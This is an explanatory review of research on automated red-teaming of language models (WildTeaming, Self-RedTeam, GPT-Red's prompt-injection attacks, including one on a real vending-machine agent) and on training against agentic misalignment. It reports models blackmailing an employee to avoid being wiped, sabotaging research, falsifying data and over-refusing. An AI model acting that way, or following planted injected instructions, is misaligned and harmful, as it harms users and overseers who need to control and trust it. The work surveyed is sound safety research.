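Most of WildTeaming's benefit is in finding several distinct attacks for the same harmful request, which the usual success rate doesn't measure. That rate is the share of requests for which a method finds at least one working attack. Against Vicuna 7B, an open chatbot, it was 93.1% for WildTeaming, 94.3% for PAIR, in which a model repeatedly edits its own attack, and 89.3% for AutoDAN, which evolves human-written templates. The researchers also measured how often each method found one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks within 30 tries, and averaged the five rates. On this measure WildTeaming scored 88.1%, PAIR 59.5% and AutoDAN 19.4%. A method that always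 found one attack and never a second would score 20%, so AutoDAN was in effect producing the same attack each time.

### When the judge is wrong

If the judge misses a failure, the target can't learn from it, and if the judge is too cautious, the target learns to refuse harmless requests. Judges can also disagree widely about the same attacks, so an attack success rate can depend as much on the judge as on the target. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for 100 specified kinds of harmful behaviour. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, counted 66 successes, while the classifier used by the benchmark's creators counted 8. In a separate test on cyberattacks, an automatic evaluation counted every prompt as a success, but human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the target.

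Most judges also recognise only familiar kinds of harm, so they can't reward an attacker for finding new ones. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) get round this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* by starting from a written description of the attacker's goal. A large model turns the description into example requests and a rubric, and a judge model applies the rubric during training. The team at NVIDIA trained Qwen3-8B on 36,220 such tasks, then tested it on goals absent from training, using detectors that had played no part in the rewards. The trained attacker succeeded more often than the original Qwen3-8B on these goals too. Because the detectors were new, the gain can't have come only from exploiting weaknesses in the training judge.

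### Why harmless look-alikes are needed

A model can learn to over-refuse even from correctly labeled data if every prompt of a certain kind deserves a refusal, as with adversarial prompts. If the developer adds harmless prompts with similarly elaborate wording, the wording no longer predicts refusal and the model has to rely on the request itself.

*WildTeaming at Scale* used this principle to build a dataset of 262,000 prompts and answers. GPT-4 wrote direct requests, half of them harmful and half harmless but suspicious-sounding. The researchers then used the tactics they had collected to make adversarial versions of both. GPT-3.5 wrote refusals for the harmful requests and helpful answers for the harmless ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general data plus different parts of the dataset to find out what each part contributed.

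| Safety data used in training | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | Adversarial harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless adversarial look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only, direct and adversarial | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Direct requests only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial prompts only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

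The model trained only on harmful prompts resisted adversarial attacks slightly better than the one trained on all four kinds of prompts, but it refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks. Anyone who measured only attack success would have chosen it. An ordinary over-refusal test would hardly have revealed the problem either. On XSTest, which uses direct questions that merely sound dangerous, this model refused 10.0% of harmless questions, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four kinds.

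The table also shows that direct and adversarial prompts can't replace each other. A model trained only on direct requests still complied with 57.5% of adversarial ones, and a model trained only on adversarial prompts still complied with 20.8% of direct ones. The 250 look-alikes in the test came from the same process as the training data, so they are weak evidence about refusals in ordinary traffic.

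### Training attacker and defender together

When models are retrained in separate rounds, the target has to defend against an attacker that has since improved. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents *Self-RedTeam*, a method that updates the attacker and target continuously. One model plays both roles, with each role's reasoning hidden from the other. The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. It wins if the target gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so a target that refuses everything will lose often.

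The attacks were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, whose attacks gradually settled on a few themes. In the best case, training cut the attack success rate against an existing chat model by 95%.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee for a simpler version of the game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the defender earns a negative reward for an unsafe answer and zero for a plain refusal. Because it can always refuse, its average reward is at least zero at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The attacker has by then chosen the prompts that give the defender the lowest reward, so the defender earns at least zero on every prompt, and every answer is safe. However, "safe" means only that the reward model scores the answer as safe, and training may never reach an exact equilibrium.

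Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against making the attacker's reward the exact opposite of the defender's, because the attacker can then win by confusing the defender until it writes gibberish, which is neither useful help nor a good refusal. Their attacker instead wins on a harmful request only if the defender complies, and on a harmless one only if the defender declines. Gibberish counts as neither complying nor declining, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. A prompt that changes the original meaning always loses to one that preserves it.

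They also use separate models for the two roles, because a model that writes harmful attacks on request is not a safe defender. The safety-trained Llama model refused to write attacks, so the researchers replaced it with a copy altered to stop refusing. NVIDIA's team, by contrast, trained an attacker from a safety-trained Qwen model.

A fixed judge can fall behind as the attacker and defender change. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge too, and the three models take turns learning. The judge learns from the latest attacks and answers, which several other models label by majority vote. The attacker earns more reward for prompts that work on several targets and loses reward for prompts that resemble its earlier successes. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful.

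These numbers encourage the defender to help, perhaps too much. If it tries to give a safe, helpful answer and fails with probability q, its average reward is:

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

This is better than refusing whenever q is below one half. At q = 0.3 the average is 0.4, so trying scores higher than refusing even though three in ten attempts produce an unsafe answer. If an unsafe answer lost 10 points instead of 1, trying would score higher only when q was below about 9%. A developer worried about very serious harms would need a penalty closer to 10 points.

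The method started from only 200 harmful requests, each rewritten in nine styles. After ten rounds, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and from 13.9% to 4.4% on another benchmark. Scores on general reasoning barely changed. Tan and colleagues did not report testing the defender on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, on which a model trained mainly on harmful requests might do badly.

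### GPT-Red

The models in these experiments were fairly small. OpenAI scaled up the approach to build GPT-Red, an attacker meant to help train its own products, which it announced on 15 July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model follow instructions its developer or user would not want. The text can be in the chat itself (direct injection) or in something the model reads while doing a job, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection). An agent that can send messages and run programs can do real damage if it follows these instructions.

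Realistic tasks take a lot of work to design, so the team converted tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email and editing code. The researchers interrupted these tasks partway through and let the attacker edit one piece of material before the defender read it. A task that once tested only whether a model could summarise search results could now also test whether it would ignore a planted instruction. OpenAI can turn new capability tasks into safety tasks in the same way.

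The attacker worked under limits meant to resemble those a real attacker would face. It could change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the system's settings or how its tools worked. It usually saw the user's latest message and the original text it was about to alter. It could also test drafts on the defender a limited number of times, and sometimes saw the defender's full response. Programs and judge models checked each final attack, and invalid attacks received no reward.

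In each round of training, the system picked a task, a defender, a place to insert the attack and a goal, such as leaking simulated private data. The attacker drafted and tested its attack, then submitted one version. The defender continued the task with the attack in place, and reinforcement learning updated both models. The attacker earned its reward if the attack met its goal within the rules. The defender earned its reward if it ignored the attack and finished the user's task. A defender that stopped work whenever it suspected an attack would not earn the reward, so the training discourages over-refusal without a separate set of harmless prompts.

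Tasks that involved harmful requests instead of injections used a different reward, based on a rubric that measured how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tried to raise this score, and the defender tried to lower it by refusing or giving only safe help. The team rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden information or that no plausible user would write.

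Early runs used a single defender, and the attacker often converged on one narrow type of attack. Adding defenders with different strengths made the attacker search for each one's weakness. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on one against the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender. TriPlay-RL instead gives a higher reward to prompts that work on several models, which favours general attacks. General attacks are useful for testing new models, but a training set also needs to cover the weaknesses specific to each model.

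In smaller experiments, the team trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that kept learning alongside them. Those trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests outside the training set. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

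The final version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5. Automation replaces a great deal of human effort here, but training the model took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues describe the run as the largest published one of its kind for safety.

### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public indirect prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

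GPT-Red's special training accounts for only part of this difference. GPT-5.5, which had no such training, roughly matched people when it had a single attempt and did considerably better when it could test its attacks on the target, though GPT-Red did better still. Practice against the target and training therefore both helped, and the 84% figure is for an attacker that had both.

Wallace and colleagues do not claim that GPT-Red is better than people at red teaming in general. They note that people may find new situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not tried. The competition could not measure that skill, because it fixed the situations and goals in advance.

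GPT-Red also worked outside a benchmark. The team gave it a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item, ordering a new item and offering it far too cheaply, and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it published the result.

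### How GPT-5.6 performed

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, and held some material back for testing. It sorted one set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half, and tested on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and held out the area of coding agents entirely.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
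|---|---|
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks | resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the set |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections in held-out settings | 0.05% succeeded |
| Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition | none succeeded, after correcting one grading error |

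The first row looks much worse than the others, partly because it includes attacks the team had selected for their strength, while the next two rows average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones. Some of the remaining failures in the first row may be grading errors, since the team says noise in the labels can keep any model below 100%. Still, nearly half of the attacks in the hardest set succeeded against GPT-5.6.

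A low success rate per attempt can also understate the risk, because an attacker who keeps trying needs only one success. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. Real attempts are not independent. A defender that resists one attack will often resist similar ones, which lowers this probability, but an attacker can also learn from each failure, which raises it.

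GPT-5.6 was clearly more robust than its predecessors. One family of direct injections that an early version of GPT-Red discovered worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red, since the two models differ in other ways, and several models between them had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. The smaller experiments with fixed and learning attackers are better evidence that the method itself helps.

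OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and found normal capabilities unaffected, but the announcement gives no figures for refusals. The claim is plausible because the defender was rewarded for finishing its task. The missing figures still matter, because the experiment with Llama 2 showed that a model can over-refuse badly even when its results against attacks look excellent.

### Attackers with other powers

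GPT-5.6's tests on new datasets and on coding agents show that its robustness extends to unfamiliar tasks, but they provide less evidence about attackers with different powers. In training, the attacker could change only one tool response or a few files. A real attacker might control several web pages and an email account and make their contents support one another. It might also plant something early in a long job that does no harm until much later. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several messages and on harmful requests, and they plan to expand all three.

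In other respects the tests were harsher than real use. GPT-Red sometimes had access to the probabilities the defender assigned to each token, which few outsiders could see. The competition tests also left out the safeguards OpenAI places around its deployed models, so their success rates may overstate what a real attacker would achieve.

Earlier results suggest that robustness carries over only partly to attacks from other sources. Against the Llama 2 model trained on all four kinds of WildTeaming data, 1.7% of adversarial prompts from WildTeaming's own test set succeeded, compared with 14.0% of jailbreak templates from another source. The second rate was still far below the 66.0% for the model without safety data. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also did well against generated attacks, but people later broke through them in a public challenge.

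GPT-5.6's perfect score on human attacks is not conclusive evidence that it can withstand human attackers, because people wrote those attacks for a 2025 competition, before the model existed, and could not adapt them to it. A harder test would give new human attackers time to study GPT-5.6 and let them choose where to attack. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red.

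## Generated scenarios and documents that teach principles

Even without an attacker such as GPT-Red, a model can misbehave because an unethical action would help it reach its goal. Anthropic tested for this in 2025 with honeypot scenarios, constructed situations that offer a model such an action. In one of them, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed him. Anthropic calls this kind of failure agentic misalignment because the model acts through tools such as email instead of only answering a user.

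In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic generated data to correct the problem. They conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the right action. The data clearly improved Claude's behaviour in the tests, but it is harder to tell whether the explanations caused the improvement.

### Why Claude 4 misbehaved

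Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks, or the safety training might have had a gap. They favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of chats without tools, so in an agentic scenario the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, probably including many from science fiction. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

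They also point out that reinforcement learning reduced misalignment even in a model trained without the new data, which would be odd if reinforcement learning had caused the problem. This is weaker evidence because they ran that experiment only on tasks chosen to teach harmlessness, so some other part of Claude 4's training could still have caused misalignment.

### Training on near-copies of the test

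For most of these experiments the team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. The main measure was the share of runs in which the model misbehaved, averaged across three honeypots that tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, this average was 22%.

The team first tried training on scenarios much like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal in the system prompt and an unethical shortcut, such as sabotaging a competing AI. A judge model removed every transcript in which the assistant took the shortcut, and the team fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest, or 30 million tokens. Misalignment fell only to 15%. Filtering with the reward model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even less well, probably because that model was poor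 at identifying good behaviour in such settings.

The researchers then kept the scenarios but changed how they generated the answers. They added instructions to the system prompt while sampling and deleted them before training, as in deliberative alignment. In the best version, the instructions were to be honest, open about uncertainty and respectful of rules, and to leave final decisions to people. Training on these answers reduced misalignment to about 3%.

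Two of the published transcripts show the difference. In one, generated without added instructions, an AI that assesses damage to boats refuses to sabotage a rival system, but most of its reasoning is about the rival's faults and its own goals. In the other, an AI with a chance to falsify performance data lists its obligations, criticises the unfair way its performance is measured, and decides to object through proper channels. Both AIs behave well, but only the second explains at any length why cheating would be wrong.

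The comparison came out much the same when the team cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap. But the added instructions changed more than the explanations. An answer from a model told to be "deeply opposed to deception" may also show firmer commitments and better judgement.

Training on about 85 million tokens of the improved honeypot data reduced misalignment to about 1%. But developers can no longer learn much from a test once they have trained a model on near-copies of it. Anthropic used such data in only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such data.

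### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In Anthropic's most efficient dataset, which contained no honeypots, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. But an earlier automated response had blacked out 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a new threshold, recommends involving the people responsible for the grid, and suggests automating only the defensive steps that are easy to reverse.

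Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced honeypot misalignment as much as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot data, a 28-fold reduction in data. The model also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to recognise honeypots.

Claude generated the data in six steps:

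1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Draft the prompt.
4. Review the prompt and improve it, for example by removing background that a real user wouldn't give.
5. Write an answer with added instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Compare the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

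The team used Sonnet 4 for this because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment. They then left out individual steps to see which mattered. Without the improved prompts from step 4, misalignment was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full pipeline's 1%. The rewritten answers from step 6 mattered much more, since a dataset made without them had hardly any effect and left misalignment at 19%.

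This is surprising, because step 5 already tells the model to follow the constitution, and similar instructions had been enough to reach 3% with honeypot data. Perhaps mediocre answers are still useful when the training scenarios closely resemble the test, but data from a different setting have to convey the principle itself. The final rewrite resembles the revisions in Constitutional AI, but uses a whole section of the constitution instead of one randomly drawn principle.

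Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) supports the emphasis on rewriting. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on advice conversations from a similar pipeline, and its behaviour improved on all four of their safety tests, which were deliberately unlike the training data. In one test, Gemini plays a therapist whose client, played by another model, has increasingly severe delusions. The researchers recommend that teams on a budget save their best model for the critique and rewrite. In their experience, a model can produce a better answer by rewriting even a bad draft than by writing the answer in one attempt.

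### Teaching with documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents rather than conversations. Kutasov and colleagues used it to teach Claude the contents of its constitution and to change what the model expects AI characters to do. The documents included blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, as well as fictional stories about AIs that behave well.

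To keep the documents varied, Claude listed about a hundred types of document and divided them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast sceptical about AI progress. It then wrote several documents for each subtype. A new copy of Claude reviewed and rewrote every draft, and a final scoring step removed documents that contradicted the constitution. Claude was told to include some critical and neutral documents and not to use overused names such as Chen and Sarah.

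Kutasov and colleagues also converted each set of documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant gives the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less than models trained on the chats. They suggest that models learn facts mainly from documents in pretraining, and learn how to use those facts from chats. A chat full of unfamiliar claims might therefore teach the assistant to make things up.

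The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with a large set of documents that emphasized positive stories. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier fall from 22% to 3%, because they cover blackmail alone and come from base models given only a small amount of generic chat training. None of the stories was written to target blackmail or the other honeypots, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding more documents kept helping, up to 350 million tokens.

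Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The stories describe a character's thoughts as well as its actions, and show what the researchers call good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm under criticism. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether this theme mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

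A model could learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. Among Anthropic's experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than the words. But the models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and even Opus 4.5 showed this gap. Google DeepMind's early models could also list the traits described in the documents before they reliably showed those traits in conversation.

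### Reinforcement learning and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether later training would undo what the documents had taught, using four versions of a small Claude model. One, the baseline, had only generic fine-tuning. The other three trained first on constitutional documents, then on either generic data, high-quality harmlessness data or conversations about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks aimed at harmlessness. The benefits of the documents and the better fine-tuning data lasted throughout this stage, and the three models still did better than the baseline at the end. This was a fairly easy test, because the reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the documents.

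A separate experiment changed the reinforcement learning tasks themselves. Most of the original tasks were chats containing a harmful request, with a short system prompt or none. The team added definitions of tools that the model could call, made the system prompts longer and more varied, and left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, but mixing in the modified tasks made honeypot behaviour improve faster, by a small but statistically significant amount. This was probably because the model learned to apply its safety training even when tools were present. The system prompts changed too, so the tools may not account for the whole effect.

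Kutasov and colleagues don't expect any of these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit badly scored tasks if training rewards doing so. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and warn that other companies' models may respond differently. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but the researchers say their auditing can't rule out scenarios in which it would choose a catastrophic action.

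### Documents about a specification

Anthropic's experiments changed many variables at once. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of whether documents change what a model learns from later examples. Midtraining is a phase between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as a phase that mixes specialised data with general text and is usually shorter than pretraining but longer than fine-tuning.

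Li and colleagues ran the test with opinions about cheese. A model that prefers cream cheese to Brie might value affordable things, or American things, or just cream cheese. They wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer affordable art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The same examples therefore taught different values, depending on which explanation the model had been trained on first.

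Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, using a specification about self-preservation. The specification explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were single-turn conversations, but the test involved emails and tools.

| Training | Misalignment, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
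| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. Adding documents also reduced the number of conversations needed. On Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning alone needed about 40 times as many examples to do as well. On Qwen3-32B, however, fine-tuning with written reasoning did as well once it had enough examples, and both methods came close to zero. A developer with plenty of good reasoning data might therefore gain little from the documents, although a harder test could still reveal a difference.

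In the discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one author explained that these agentic tests used models that had already learned to follow instructions, to see whether the method would help production models. Normally, the model trains on the documents before it learns to act as an assistant.

The cheese result has turned out to be less dependable. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models. They argue that documents praising America could make a model more pro-American on their own, without changing what it learns from the cheese conversations. To separate the two effects, they measured a trait T, such as pro-American opinion, under all four combinations of training and calculated:

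interaction = T(both) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 0.40 with neither kind of data, 0.45 with conversations only, 0.60 with documents only and 0.80 with both. The interaction is 0.80 − 0.45 − 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.15, which is how much more the documents and conversations add together than the sum of their separate effects. Across six models and two values, Baines and colleagues found a clear positive interaction in six of twelve cases, a marginal one in another, and no significant one in the other five. Llama had the largest interaction for America and none for affordability. So explanations can steer what a model learns from examples, but not reliably at this scale.

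### Changing what pretraining says about AI

If models learn how AIs behave from fiction and news, a developer could change that text from the start of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary web text, and another used text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% generated documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices, in which the AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

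The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose between its developers' goals and its own. The researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
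|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because random choices would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% results could partly reflect models that can't tell the options apart. The 9% result can't be chance, and the 6% result on questions without matching documents shows that the model hadn't just memorised answers.

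All four models then had the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the two models chose misaligned actions 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively. Adding the documents late could save money, because each full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. The documents lowered average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

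Tice and colleagues acknowledge that two-option questions are a simple measure, and that their models were too weak for agentic tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) addressed some of these limitations. Its researchers trained copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning and code, but no safety training. On the original questions, the good documents still helped and the bad ones still hurt, though both effects were smaller. In most of the chat tests, the two copies scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as a model trained on neither set. In agentic tests, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

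If documents about misbehaving AIs help as much as documents about well-behaved ones, the model can't simply be copying the characters. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make alignment problems more salient, so the model learns good behaviour faster in later training. OpenAI's results show that a large effect on questions closely related to the documents can disappear in agentic work. They don't contradict Anthropic's results, because OpenAI used a different kind of document and left out safety training.

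*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a blog post, raises a more speculative worry. A capable model might recognise the documents as fabricated, since nothing else in its training data refers to them, and come to distrust the developer that planted them. A reader replied that developers can tell the model that the stories are synthetic, and cited a 2025 experiment in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little or no difference to this kind of training. However, the experiment used present-day models, and the worry is about models that understand their own situation much better.

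### Reasons or better examples

Kutasov and colleagues' experiments show that two sets of answers with the same final action can have very different effects, but not that the explanations caused the difference. The final rewrite in the advice pipeline could have improved the practical advice, the tone and the match with the constitution as well as the explanation. A more convincing experiment would keep the action and advice fixed and replace only the reasons with irrelevant text of the same length.

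Li and colleagues came closer to such an experiment by comparing three specifications with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment. Explanations had a clearer advantage over subrules in preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations therefore seem to make models less likely to reinterpret rules in this way, but much of the overall benefit may come from describing the desired behaviour in more detail.

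Examples also seem to matter inside the documents. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about a set of seven rules, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations of only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents containing worked examples of those two rules with the same amount of general description.

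Diversity is another plausible cause, since the unused tool definitions helped even though they only made the situations more varied and gave the model no new reasons. Google DeepMind had a problem with a dataset that had too little variety. Its researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they generated examples in which it did. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

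Reinforcement learning can also generalise broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Training on well-chosen scenarios may therefore achieve some of what Anthropic attributes to teaching principles.

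Changed expectations about AI characters probably explain part of the effect of stories, given how much Sonnet 4's behaviour depended on the AI's name. They explain the effect of the advice data less well, because those conversations show an assistant helping a person, not an AI facing its own temptation. The safest conclusion is that developers should generate varied situations and focus mostly on the quality of the answers, including their explanations. Anthropic recommends combining principles with demonstrations, and other groups' results support that more strongly than choosing principles over demonstrations.

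### A few contrary examples

Real training data are never perfectly consistent, and Baines and colleagues tested how much inconsistency the documents can withstand. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign trading voyages to crews. Under the Charter, a set of fairness rules, each voyage goes to the qualified crew that has had the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. A profit-seeking dispatcher picks the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers that follow the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the Charter was also the cheapest.

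When the Charter and profit later pointed to different crews, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the Charter, and compliance fell to 13%. The documents had led the model to follow the Charter when the examples were consistent with either choice, but a small number of examples that clearly favoured profit outweighed them.

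Documents did offer some protection in the agentic misalignment test. When Baines and colleagues made 2% of the fine-tuning answers contradict the specification, misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B was 31% with the documents and 65% without them. With no contradictory answers, misalignment with the documents was 6%.

The type of later training also mattered. In the dispatch task, Gemma 4 models trained on Charter documents followed the Charter 34 percentage points more often than a control after supervised fine-tuning, but only 8 points more often after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the Charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

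Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, used a simple fictional task, and expect that frontier developers have better methods. Still, one finding should concern any developer who checks a model by asking about its values. The model that followed the Charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time knew the Charter's rules about equally well and endorsed them in conversation at about the same rate.

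## Errors and traits inherited from the generating model

A model's faults can pass into the data it writes, and from there into the next model. Anthropic's choice of Sonnet 4 over the less well-behaved Opus 4 to write its advice data makes sense only if this can happen. A wrong answer that a student model learns from its teacher is easy to spot, but other faults are much harder to notice because each generated example looks fine on its own.

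### Judges that favour their own writing

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own answers above answers that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) tested three models, and each could tell its own text from other text more than half the time. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to recognise their own text better or worse, self-preference rose and fell in proportion.

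Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model facing a much weaker opponent may be right to prefer its own answer every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) adds that many studies drew judges and competitors from the same pool, so each judge faced different competitors. The judge used by Peng and colleagues usually preferred its own text to human text, but this too may reflect quality rather than bias.

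Human verdicts can separate a judge model's bias towards its own answers from the quality of those answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares how often a judge wrongly picks its own answer with how often it wrongly rejects it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people prefer the judge's answer in 70 of 100 pairs. The judge picks its own answer in 68 of those 70 pairs and in 9 of the other 30. It therefore wrongly rejects its own answer in about 3% of the pairs where people prefer it, and wrongly picks it in 30% of the pairs where they don't, a bias of 27 points. The overall rates would have looked close, since the judge chose its own answer in 77% of all pairs and people chose it in 70%.

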